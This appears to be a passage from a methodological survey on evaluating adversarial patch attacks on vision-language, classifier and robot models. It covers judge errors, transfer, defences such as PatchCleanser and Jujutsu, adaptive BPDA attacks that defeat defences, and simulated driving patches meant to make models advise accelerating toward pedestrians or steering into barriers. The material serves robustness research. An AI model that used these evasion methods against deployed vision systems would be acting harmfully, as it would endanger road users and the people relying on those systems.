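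| Conditions | Patch size, pixel range, access and budget | 50 iterations or 10,000 |
| Combining tries | Average result or best result | All positions, or the best of 50 |

The second requirement, accurate measurement, fails most easily when a judge scores text. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The expected ASR is

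ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured ASRs are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, but 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. An overall accuracy for the judge is therefore not enough. If a researcher has people label a sample of answers for each model, they can estimate both rates and solve the equation for the true value:

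α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives 0.5 for both models. The correction is unreliable when TPR and FPR are close, because small errors in either then greatly change the result.

The judge's errors can also differ between attacks on the same model. A patch showing a visible toaster may lead a VLM to write "a dog next to a sticker of a toaster", which a judge may wrongly count as a success. Whole-image noise gives the model no sticker to describe, so the judge's false positive rate will probably be lower there. The patch could therefore score higher than the noise only because of the judge's mistakes. Labelling some answers from each attack by hand would show whether this happened.

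Shahgir and colleagues measured an average success rate of 50.5% for M-Attack-V2 on six open vision-language models, and Zhao and colleagues measured 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Both used a language model as judge, 300 steps and the same pixel bound. These results don't show that the commercial model is less robust than the open ones, because the studies used different image pairs, and one optimised the attack on three image encoders and the other on four. Either difference could account for the 11-point gap. Testing all seven models on the same attacked images, with one judge whose errors are known for each model, would settle the question.

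These requirements apply to claims that one attack or model is better than another. A single verified success is enough to show that an attack is possible, whatever its success rate.

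## Testing whether a patch survives transformations, other models and defences

Papers call a patch "robust" when it has any of four properties. It may keep working after someone rotates the image, on a model the attacker never used, against a defence, or on paper in front of a camera. A patch can have one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own test:

| Property | What the researcher does with the finished patch | What to report |
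|---|---|---|
| Survives transformations | Changes its position, angle, scale, lighting or compression | ASR over a stated range of transformations |
| Transfers | Tries it on another model or prompt | ASR for each pair of source and target |
| Survives defences | Adds a step that finds or weakens patches | ASR or robust accuracy, and clean accuracy, all with the defence on |
| Survives printing | Prints and photographs it | ASR over photographs or video frames, by scene and distance |

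Results for defences should include clean accuracy because a defence can stop patches by damaging every image it processes.

### Transformation ranges

Liu, Chen and Hu optimised their camouflaged patch over random transformations so that it would work when printed. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, did the same for patches in a driving simulator. Their ranges were very different:

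| Transformation | Liu, Chen and Hu | Fernandez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Up to 30° each way | None |
| Scale | Up to 15% each way | None |
| Bending | Up to 10% of the patch size | None |
| Shift | Random, no range given | Up to 5 pixels each way |
| A pixel of brightness 0.5 can become | 0.32 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

The last row follows from the brightness formulas in the two papers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

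The attack success rate (ASR) depends on the test range as well as the training range. Suppose a patch succeeds on 90% of images at rotations of up to 30° and on 10% beyond that. Its ASR is 90% when tested with random rotations of up to 30°, but 37% with rotations of up to 90°. A test within the training range shows how well the optimisation worked, while a wider test also shows how well the patch works under conditions it wasn't optimised for. A reader therefore needs to know both ranges to interpret the result.

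A patch trained with EOT will usually lose to one trained without it if the test uses a single fixed position. Let g(p, t) be the success rate of patch p under transformation t, and let t₀ be the test position. An attack without EOT looks for the patch with the highest g(p, t₀), while EOT looks for the patch with the highest average of g(p, t) over many transformations. The best patch for t₀ must do at least as well there as any other patch, including the best EOT patch. These invented success rates show the trade-off:

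| Training | At the test position | Ten pixels to the side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test position only | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| EOT over both positions | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |

The patch without EOT leads by 20 points in the first column and trails by 22.5 in the last. Testing every patch in both conditions shows how much success at the fixed position the attacker gave up to make the patch tolerate movement. The EOT patch can still do better at the fixed position if optimization of the other patch stopped early or got stuck.

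### Reading a transfer table

A transfer table has a row for each model the attacker used to make a patch and a column for each model the researcher tested it on. The numbers below are invented success rates for three VLMs. A and B share an image encoder, and C has a different one.

| Patch made on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 70% | 12% |
| B | 66% | 82% | 9% |
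| C | 14% | 11% | 78% |
| Unoptimised picture of the target | 8% | 7% | 10% |

The cells where source and target are the same give white-box results. They are the ones to read first because if a patch fails on its own source model, its failure elsewhere shows nothing about transfer. Each row shows how well one patch works on other models, and each column shows which patches affect one model.

Optimisation adds less than three points when the encoder changes. The four cells whose source and target models have different encoders average 11.5%, and the unoptimised picture averages 8.75% on the same targets. Averaging all six cells with different source and target models gives 30%, which looks like moderate transfer only because two of the cells, at 70% and 66%, come from the pair with the same encoder. Including the white-box cells would raise the average to 47% and make it even more misleading.

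A table for prompts works the same way, with questions in place of models. The test questions should differ in content from the training questions, because a patch trained on "What is in this picture?" may well work on "What does this picture show?" and still fail on "How many people are there?"

Ready-made patches such as those in *ImageNet-Patch* test only transfer, so a classifier that resists them may still fail against a patch made to attack it.

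### Two models with the same encoder

A typical VLM uses an encoder E to turn the image x into features E(x). A small connecting network passes these to a language model, which writes the answer. If two VLMs use the same encoder with the same weights, a patch that moves E(x) close to the features of a stop sign does so in both. The results can then differ only if the later parts of the two models respond differently to those features. Success on both is therefore evidence that the patch fools that encoder, and weaker evidence that it fools VLMs in general.

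*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this. It aligns the encoder's embedding of an image with that of a target. According to the paper, an attacker can use images made on an open model against any system with the same encoder. The attack makes small changes to the image instead of adding a patch, so it doesn't show how much a shared encoder helps a patch.

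Common sets of test models contain the same overlap. Ai and colleagues used BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP take their image encoder from BLIP-2, so the four models have only two different encoders. A patch that transfers among the first three may work only on the encoder they share.

A researcher could also use these models to measure the encoder's role in transfer, by making a patch on InstructBLIP and testing it on BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5. In the versions Ai and colleagues used, BLIP-2 has the same encoder as InstructBLIP but builds on the language model OPT-2.7B instead of Vicuna-7B. LLaVA-1.5 has a different encoder but a related language model, also built on Vicuna-7B. If the patch works on BLIP-2 but not on LLaVA-1.5, the shared encoder is the likely reason for the transfer.

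### How three defences work

Local gradient smoothing, by Naseer and colleagues, relies on neighbouring pixels differing more sharply inside a patch than in most of a photograph. It has three steps:

1. Measure how sharply the image changes at each pixel, and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1.
2. Divide them into overlapping blocks of 15×15 pixels, and set every block with an average of 0.1 or less to zero.
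3. Multiply each pixel of the image by 1 − λg, where g is the remaining value at that pixel and λ sets the strength of the smoothing.

With λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with g above 0.43 turns black. The defence also darkens sharp natural textures, which lowers clean accuracy.

Jujutsu, by Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, looks for a region that changes the label of any image it appears in:

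1. Compute a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the predicted class, and blur it so that dense regions stand out.
2. Draw a box around the highest point, covering about 20% of the image.
3. Copy the contents of the box into two other images, placing them over the least important region.
4. If both images now get the same label as the original image, treat the box as containing a patch.
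5. Erase the box, fill the gap with a generative network, and classify the repaired image. If the label stays the same, treat the detection as a false alarm.

Against universal patches covering 5% to 7% of ImageNet images, Jujutsu detected 96.9% of attacks and restored the correct label in 77.5% of cases. It wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean images. The 77.5% figure isn't directly comparable with the undefended classifier's 74.2% accuracy on clean images, because the paper defines an adversarial example as starting from an image that the classifier got right.

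Step 4 assumes that the patch also works on other images. A patch made for one image may not, which probably explains why Dutta and Zhang's masked PGD patches usually evaded Jujutsu. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman also report very limited success in extending Jujutsu to untargeted attacks.

PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, doesn't need to recognise a patch. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one of them covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is:

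1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label, and classify the image again with that mask and every possible second mask.
3. If all of these two-mask predictions agree with the minority label, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the classifier label most of the masked images "cat". When a mask covers the patch, the classifier answers "dog". Adding any second mask leaves the patch covered, so the label stays "dog" and the defence returns it. Under another mask, the patch may remain visible and the classifier may answer "fox". At least one second mask then covers the patch and changes the answer to "dog", so the defence rejects "fox".

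### Empirical and certified robust accuracy

The argument about the dog holds for any pixel values in the patch if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A researcher can check this without running an attack. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs and 36 single masks to test. The share of test images that pass is the certified robust accuracy.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified robust accuracy of 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels. For at least 62.1% of the test images, no such patch at any position can cause an error, even if the attacker knows the defence. The guarantee doesn't extend to a square covering 3%, two separate patches or a frame around the image. Chiang and colleagues note that a certificate for a square also covers any shape that fits inside it.

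Chiang and colleagues had introduced certified patch defences with a different method, interval bound propagation. It lets every patch pixel range from 0 to 1, keeps the other pixels fixed, and computes lower and upper bounds on the output of each part of the network. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds its closest rival's by 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the value of a patch pixel. The lead is between 0.3 and 0.8, so no value of p can change the label. The bounds become loose in deep networks, and Xiang and colleagues describe the method as practical only for small models and low-resolution images.

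Empirical robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains under the attacks a researcher actually ran. A stronger attack could lower it, so it is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible patch. Certified accuracy is a lower bound for patches within its limits:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best possible patch ≤ empirical robust accuracy

These bounds apply to the same defended model, test images and permitted patches. Comparing one defence's certified accuracy with another's empirical accuracy can be misleading. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman list a robust accuracy of 77.5% for Jujutsu and 11.7% for PatchGuard, an earlier certified defence, but explain that PatchGuard's figure is a provable lower bound. Their table therefore can't show how the two would rank under the same strong attack.

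### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack optimises the patch with the defence in place. Some defences contain steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) can get around this. It runs the defence normally in the forward pass, then computes gradients in the backward pass as if the defence had returned its input unchanged.

Naseer and colleagues tested several defences on Inception v3 with LaVAN patches covering 2% of the image. The accuracies below come from attacks that ignored the defence. The last column gives the success rate of LaVAN with BPDA, on a separate sample of 1,000 images:

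| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under LaVAN | Success of LaVAN with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 88% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.1% | 70.9% | 18% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.8% | 67.7% | 25.6% |
| Median filter | 70.6% | 63.9% | 75% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 73.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 72.8% | 13.4% | 83% |

The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, appears nearly as effective as local gradient smoothing until the attack takes the filter into account. Under digital watermarking, accuracy is 15 points higher on patched images than on clean ones. This defence alters the region that most influences the prediction. In a clean image that region is often the object, but a LaVAN patch draws the defence away from the object. An attacker who knows this has no reason to make such a conspicuous patch.

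Chiang and colleagues broke local gradient smoothing by computing gradients through the smoothing step, although the table makes the defence look resistant to adaptive attacks. The earlier BPDA attack ignored how smoothing changes each pixel, so it couldn't steer the patch toward patterns that survive smoothing. The attacks also had different goals, since Naseer and colleagues required a chosen target class and Chiang and colleagues counted any error. Surviving BPDA is therefore weak evidence for a defence if a more accurate gradient is available.

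Limited compute can also weaken an adaptive attack. To evade Jujutsu's detector, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman added a penalty for patches that stand out in the saliency map. The attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 4.9%. They attribute this to a conflict between controlling the prediction and staying inconspicuous. But each step needed several extra passes, and they estimated that one patch would take 540 days with their usual saliency settings. They cut the samples per saliency map from 50 to 5, used only 200 training images, and finished in 18 days. Some of the fall in success rate may come from these reductions.

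### Why JPEG and rotation say little

Papers on new attacks often test their patches against JPEG compression or random rotation and call the patch robust when it survives. These are weak tests for a patch. JPEG removes fine detail, which can destroy faint noise, but a classic patch contains changes large enough to survive. A claim that a patch survives JPEG also means little without the quality setting. At quality 80, JPEG raised Inception v3's accuracy under LaVAN only from 11.0% to 18.1%. At quality 10, accuracy under attack reached 53.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 60.3%.

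Rotation is an even easier test if the attacker trained the patch on rotated images. Rotation results belong with the transformation tests because no part of the system is designed to detect the patch.

Ai and colleagues tested HardPatch against rotation, smoothing, JPEG, colour distortion and a method they call patch diffusion, measuring the similarity between the model's answer and the target text. Random rotation lowered the average similarity over four VLMs and three tasks from 0.845 to 0.789, and they conclude that the attack is robust. On ImageNet, the other four defences lowered the averages for three VLMs from 0.831–0.859 to 0.709–0.794. All 12 averages under these defences are below 0.8, the score a targeted attack must exceed to count as successful in the paper. The averages don't show how many individual answers stayed above 0.8, and the tables omit the rotation angle and the JPEG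 quality.

### Patch defences on VLMs

Many defences for VLMs were designed for faint noise over the whole image. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) divides VLM defences into those that change the training, those that update the model during use, and those that need no training and alter the input or its features. *Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition* (Patel, Allie and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence of the last type, which compresses the encoder's features to filter out noise. On Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, it raised the share of attacked searches whose first result was correct from 7.5% to 19.8%. We can't predict from this figure how the defence would handle a patch, because a patch may change a few tokens strongly while noise changes all of them slightly.

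The defence in *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. It paraphrases the prompt, splits the question into parts and combines the answers. This might stop a patch that depends on one wording, but an adaptive attacker could optimise the patch over many paraphrases. For robot policies, *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* pairs its patch attack with adversarial fine-tuning.

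Liu, Chen and Hu ran patch defences on LLaVA-1.5 directly. Jedi looks for regions of unusually high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixels are. The JPEG method here compresses the image and looks for regions that respond differently from the rest. These are the success rates of the two patch attacks:

| Attack | No defence, exact match | PatchCleanser | Jedi | JPEG-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
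| AnyDoor | 71.4% | 72.6% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Spatial-spectral patch | 87.5% | 86.2% | 80.7% | 78.4% |

The paper doesn't specify whether the defended rates require an exact match, so small differences from the first column mean little. PatchCleanser had almost no effect on either attack. Its guarantee covers correct image labels under a patch of limited size, so these results don't contradict it. The spatial-spectral patch covers at least 15% of the image at common input sizes, and AnyDoor's corners and border aren't a single square. PatchCleanser also compares labels, while LLaVA writes sentences whose wording can change with each mask. Liu, Chen and Hu don't explain how they adapted PatchCleanser, for example whether they counted two paraphrases as agreement.

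The spatial and spectral terms in the new patch's loss can explain the gap between the attacks under the other two defences, Jedi and the JPEG detector. These terms make the patch resemble the rest of the image, which is close to what both defences check. AnyDoor has no such terms, so the table compares a partly adaptive attack with a non-adaptive baseline. Adding the same terms to AnyDoor's loss would show whether the rest of the new method also helps.

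### Printed patches

A printer can't reproduce every colour, and a camera adds blur, noise and its own colour correction. The usual test is to print the patch, photograph it and count successes. For the spatial-spectral patch, exact matches were 12 to 14 percentage points lower in the printed test than in the digital one on all four VLMs. Part of that difference could come from the scenes, because the digital test used MS-COCO images and the printed test used 100 new photographs. To isolate the effect of printing and photographing, testers could photograph each scene without the patch, paste the patch in digitally at the same place and size, and compare the results with those for the printed version.

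Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman printed the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues and filmed it in various positions beside a phone. The patch caused the targeted error in 80% of about 430 frames. Jujutsu erased and refilled half of the suspicious region, which restored the correct label in 95.3% of the successfully attacked frames. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 430 frames of one phone provide much less evidence than 430 separate scenes. The team also enlarged Jujutsu's detection box because the printed patch covered more of the picture than their digital patches. A defender who doesn't know the patch's size in advance couldn't make that adjustment.

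### Three driving models in CARLA

Fernandez and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to compare three open VLMs that recommend driving actions from camera images: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They built two scenes. In the first, a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and the patch fills a one-metre-square advertising panel on a bus shelter. The attacker wants the model to recommend accelerating. In the second, a car drives at 85 km/h next to a concrete barrier, and the patch fills a billboard measuring two metres by one. The attacker wants the model to recommend turning right, toward the barrier.

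Dolphins writes a free description, OmniDrive adds 3D coordinates to its text, and LeapVAD identifies critical objects before it decides. To use one loss for these different outputs, Fernandez and colleagues passed each answer through CLIP's text encoder and measured its cosine similarity to a target such as "The driver should turn right to exit the highway". This makes the optimisation objective comparable across models, but calculating the success rate still requires a rule for deciding which action an answer recommends, and the paper doesn't give one.

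In each of 150 iterations, the black-box search tried adding and subtracting 20 random noise patterns, then moved the patch in the directions that gave better answers. That makes 6,000 candidate patches, which the paper equates with about 6,000 queries. But the paper also describes averaging each candidate's loss over five random transformations, which would require 30,000 queries.

The success rates are shares of video frames, taken every half second as the car approached. The last column gives the share of crosswalk frames in which the model mentioned the pedestrian, as judged by keywords:

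| Model | Crosswalk ASR | Highway ASR | Combined ASR | Baseline rate of unsafe advice | Pedestrian mentioned, without / with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% | 92.3% / 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% | 89.7% / 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% | 94.6% / 48.2% |

The attack clearly changed the advice of all three models, but the table isn't enough to rank them. Their combined rates differ by at most 2.5 points, and the stated uncertainties are 2.4 to 3.1 points. The order also changes between scenes, with LeapVAD the least affected at the crosswalk and the most affected on the highway.

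Mentioning the pedestrian didn't always prevent dangerous advice. LeapVAD recommended accelerating in 68.4% of crosswalk frames and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6%. Some of these mentions may be false positives, because the keyword "crossing" could refer to the crosswalk.

Fernandez and colleagues report that the attack failed beyond 30 metres, where the patch looks small, and within 5 metres, where it looks distorted. They describe OmniDrive as the most vulnerable between 10 and 25 metres, with success rates of 82% to 91% at the crosswalk and 85% to 90% on the highway. LeapVAD's rates in that range were 8 to 16 points lower than the others'. Yet OmniDrive has the lowest combined rate in the table, which is possible only if the attack on it did much worse at other distances. On the highway, the car moves almost 12 metres between frames, so each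 approach contributes only one or two frames between 10 and 25 metres.

The patch also has to survive a large loss of detail. At 10 metres, the crosswalk patch fills 5% to 7% of the frame's width, or 96 to 134 of 1,920 pixels. Dolphins takes 336×336 images, so if it shrinks the whole frame to that size, a patch optimised at 512 pixels wide becomes 17 to 24 pixels wide. The listed transformations don't include changes of scale, although the patch looks three times as wide at 10 metres as at 30.

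It is unclear whether each model had its own patch. In one passage the search queries Dolphins, while others refer to the VLMs in general. If the search queried only Dolphins, the rates for OmniDrive and LeapVAD measure transfer, and the near-equal results would be a surprising finding about transfer rather than about the models' own weaknesses. Fernandez and colleagues link the differences to the way each model connects vision and language, but the models also differ in their encoders, language models and training, and three models are too few to separate these causes.

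The attack succeeded in 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, or about three to four seconds, so a majority vote over three to five frames would not remove it. The resulting danger is less certain because the study counts recommended actions and does not report collisions. A car with a separate emergency brake might not follow the recommendation.

Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier work in which weaknesses found in simulation carried over to physical systems, but they leave closed-course tests with real displays for future work. They never printed their patches or filmed them with a real camera, and their scenes came from a single CARLA town with one forward camera. Rain, glare, dirt on the panel or a passing lorry could weaken the attack. A real display could also change its image as a car approaches, which the fixed patch in the simulator can't do.

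## Control patches and statistical tests

Optimisation may explain only part of the success of a patch that survives printing, transfer or a defence. The patch also hides some of the scene and adds a texture that the model has rarely seen, and it may look like the target object or spell out its name. Researchers use control patches to measure these effects. When they compare two attacks, they also have to check whether the difference between them could be due to chance.

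### What each control rules out

| Control | Rival explanation | How to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Blank patch | Occlusion: the patch hides something the model needs | One flat colour |
| Random patch | Unusual texture: any busy pattern disturbs the model | Random pixels or blocks |
| Picture of the target | Ordinary recognition: the model reports an object that really is in the image | A photograph of the target object |
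| Printed word | Reading: the model repeats a word in the image | The target's name in plain lettering |

Each control needs the same size, positions, transformations and number of tries as the optimised patch. Suppose a targeted patch succeeds on 70% of images, a blank patch on 1%, a random patch on 2%, a picture of the target on 20% and its printed name on 45%. Optimisation then adds 25 percentage points to what an attacker could achieve by writing the target's name. The control rates shouldn't be added together, because the printed name also covers part of the scene, as the blank patch does.

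Blank and random patches matter most for untargeted attacks, since covering an object can easily cause an error but rarely causes the specific error the attacker wants. For targeted attacks, the more demanding controls are usually patches showing the target class's printed name or a picture of it, such as the toaster photograph that Brown and colleagues used.

If the model shrinks the image, a random patch can become a nearly blank grey one. For example, averaging each 3×3 block of independent random pixels cuts their contrast to a third. Using random blocks several pixels wide avoids this. Another option is to cut the optimised patch into blocks and shuffle them, which keeps its colours and contrast but destroys its larger structure.

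### Printed words on vision-language models

For CLIP-like models, reading is a serious rival explanation for a patch's success, since plain text patches succeeded 83.4% of the time in tests by Iablochnikov and Rogachev. *Dyslexify* (2025) helps explain this result with an experiment in which researchers printed a wrong class name at a random place in each image, then trained a linear classifier to recover the word from the encoder's internal values. With values from the final layer, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time for every CLIP model tested.

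Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured how often such words mislead a model. They photographed 1,162 scenes, each with an object and a sticky note bearing the name of something else. As a control, they painted over the writing in the note's own colour, which leaves a blank patch of the same size in the same place. They also made a version with the word printed digitally on the note. The models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. These are some of the accuracies:

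| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Accuracy with the blank note is close to 100%, so occlusion explains almost none of the errors. Across 99 CLIP-like models, handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and digital text by 36. Both LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row, but the larger one is much less affected by the words. A patch study on LLaVA-1.6 7B therefore needs a printed-word control more urgently than one on GPT-4o. The attack is easier because the model can choose only between two names.

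Newer models can still be misled. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, overlaid false statements on videos and asked multiple-choice questions with four options. On videos from the LLaVA-Video dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-VL-30B 27.6%. On videos from TemporalBench, the rates were 61.9% and 15.7%. Guessing would give 25%, so the text must have drawn Qwen3-VL-30B toward wrong answers on TemporalBench. These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong without the text.

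A control can also contain text. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, pasted a word naming an absent object onto each image, and then a word naming the object that was present. They define a model's reliance on text as

reliance = Pr(wrong answer | misleading word) − Pr(wrong answer | correct word)

Both images contain pasted text, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of covering part of the picture with text. Among 30 open VLMs, those with higher reliance tended to give more false "yes" answers when shown the real stickers from *SCAM* (rank correlation 0.76). For nine models that Mohammad and Younis hadn't used to design the score, the correlation was 0.93. However, a correct word may help the model, which would make the difference larger than the harm done by the misleading word. Adding a version with an unrelated word, such as "Tuesday", would separate the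 two effects.

### The EDPA study

The robot study *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* includes a random-patch control, and it changes the result considerably. The study's attack, EDPA, disturbs the image encoder's output without using the robot's actions. Let p_i be the embedding of image token i without the patch, p′_i its embedding with the patch, and w_j the embedding of token j in the instruction. The attack maximises a weighted sum of two losses:

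L_align = average over i and j of |cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p′_i, w_j)|

L_patch = −average over i of log [ exp(cos(p_i, p′_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(p_i, p′_j)/τ) ]

L_align rises when the patch changes how similar the image tokens are to the words of the instruction. L_patch rises when a patched image token is no longer more similar to its own clean version than the other patched tokens are. The constant τ controls how sharply L_patch responds to differences in similarity. The main experiments weight L_patch at 0.8 and L_align at 0.2. The paper swaps the headings of the two formulas, so anyone who reimplements the attack should identify each loss by its symbol.

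The researchers optimised 50×50 patches for 50,000 iterations, with 16 images in each, and tested them on the four LIBERO suites. Each suite has ten tasks with 50 attempts per task, and they averaged the results over three random seeds. The control was a patch of Gaussian noise of the same size. The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates, averaged over the four suites:

| Patch | Original encoder | After adversarial fine-tuning |
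|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100.0% | 65.8% |

EDPA raised the failure rate by 74.7 percentage points over clean inputs, almost quadrupling it. The researchers write this increase as a percentage. The increase over random noise is 53.3 points in the table and 53.0 in the text. Using the table's figure, noise alone accounts for 21.4 of the 74.7 points, or 29%.

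The researchers did not test a blank patch, so it isn't clear how much of the noise patch's effect came from covering objects and how much from its texture. They acknowledge that a patch may sometimes hide something important. They also noticed that the optimised patches resemble robot arms, and suggest that the encoders have overfitted to the arms that appear throughout their training images. A photograph of a robot arm would be a useful control. If it caused nearly as many failures as EDPA, the encoders' ordinary recognition of robot arms would explain most of the attack's success.

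A control can matter even more when an attack is weak. The researchers also made patches using each model's base version, before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO, and tested how well the patches transferred. The other two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, have a second camera on the wrist, so the researchers made a separate patch for each camera.

| Failure rate | No patch | Random noise | EDPA made on base model | EDPA made on victim |
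|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 75.1% | 100.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 46.1% |

For the transferred patch on π0, the researchers report an increase of 9.3 points over clean inputs. Only 4.5 points remain after subtracting the effect of noise.

The control also has to cover the same tasks as the attack. In another test, the researchers made patches on the Spatial suite and tried them on the other three. They report that π0's failure rate rose by 33.7 points, which matches the average failure rate under attack on those three suites minus the clean average on all four. When the clean average covers only the same three suites, the increase is 29.9 points.

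The study's defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the image encoder to give patched images the features that the original encoder gave the clean ones, while keeping the features of clean images unchanged. This lowered the failure rate by 34.2 points under EDPA, 36.0 under UPA and 19.1 under UADA, and raised it by about 1.5 on clean inputs. Under random noise, the failure rate fell by 19.6 points (the text gives 21.5), almost to the clean rate. Under EDPA, it was still 39.0 points above the clean rate and 38.6 above the rate under noise. Protection also varied by suite. Under EDPA, 91.2% of attempts still failed on Long, compared with 39.4% on Spatial.

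### An interval for a single success rate

Even with good controls, a success rate from a small test is uncertain. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers with the name of the requested object into simulated homes, where a robot using CLIP could mistake another object for it. They report a success rate of 67.8%, but they could clearly attribute a failure to the sticker in only 59 of 1,199 episodes, so the rate represents 40 successes out of 59.

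A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. If p is the observed rate in n independent trials, the interval is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 40 successes in 59 trials, it runs from 55.1% to 78.3%. A competing attack that scored 75% on similar episodes wouldn't clearly be better.

The simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) fails when every attack succeeds. For 100 successes in 100 trials, it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%.

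### Two attacks on the same images

Suppose attack A succeeds on 150 of 200 images and attack B succeeds on 164 of the same 200. Their success rates are 75% and 82%, with Wilson intervals of 68.6% to 80.5% and 76.1% to 86.7%. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether B is better, because it doesn't account for both attacks being tested on the same images. Some images are easy for both attacks and others are hard for both, and neither kind helps determine which attack is stronger.

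McNemar's test uses only the images on which the attacks disagree. If b images fall only to A and c only to B, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the attacks are equally strong, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The totals of 150 and 164 are compatible with very different patterns of disagreement:

| Images that fall to | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
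|---|---|---|
| Both attacks | 140 | 120 |
| A only | 10 | 30 |
| B only | 24 | 44 |
| Neither | 26 | 6 |
| McNemar statistic | 5.76 | 2.65 |
| p-value | About 0.02 | About 0.10 |

A gap of 14 images would be unusual for equally strong attacks if they disagreed on few images, but it could easily be due to chance if they disagreed on many. An approximate 95% interval for B's lead is 1.4 to 12.6 points in the first case and −1.4 to 15.4 in the second. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two totals, so a paper should also report b and c, or the result for every image.

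The handwritten and digital words in *SCAM* are a real example of paired attacks. Averaged over the text-generating models, both versions succeeded on 201 images, only the handwritten one on 124, only the digital one on 96, and neither on 741. If these were counts for one model, McNemar's statistic would be 3.56 and the p-value about 0.06. Of the 1,162 images, only the 220 on which exactly one version succeeded would help decide which version is stronger.

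When b + c is small, an exact version of the test uses coin-toss probabilities instead of the approximation. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) uses it in a study of whether VLMs follow an incentive to misreport a scene. Each model receives each scene both as an image and as text, and the test compares the two conditions.

The study also applies the Holm correction, because testing several models makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. With three p-values, the correction multiplies the smallest by three and the next by two, and leaves the largest unchanged. Values of 0.016, 0.03 and 0.20 become 0.048, 0.06 and 0.20, so only the smallest stays below 0.05. A patch paper that compares a new attack with several baselines on several models needs the same correction.

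### Seeds, target classes and prompts

McNemar's test treats the images as a sample from a larger set but the patches as fixed. This matters most for universal patches. If a researcher makes one universal patch with each of two attacks and tests both on 10,000 images, a tiny p-value shows that these two patches differ, but not that the attacks would differ if rerun, because the test includes only one patch from each attack. The problem is less severe with per-image patches, because each image has its own optimisation run.

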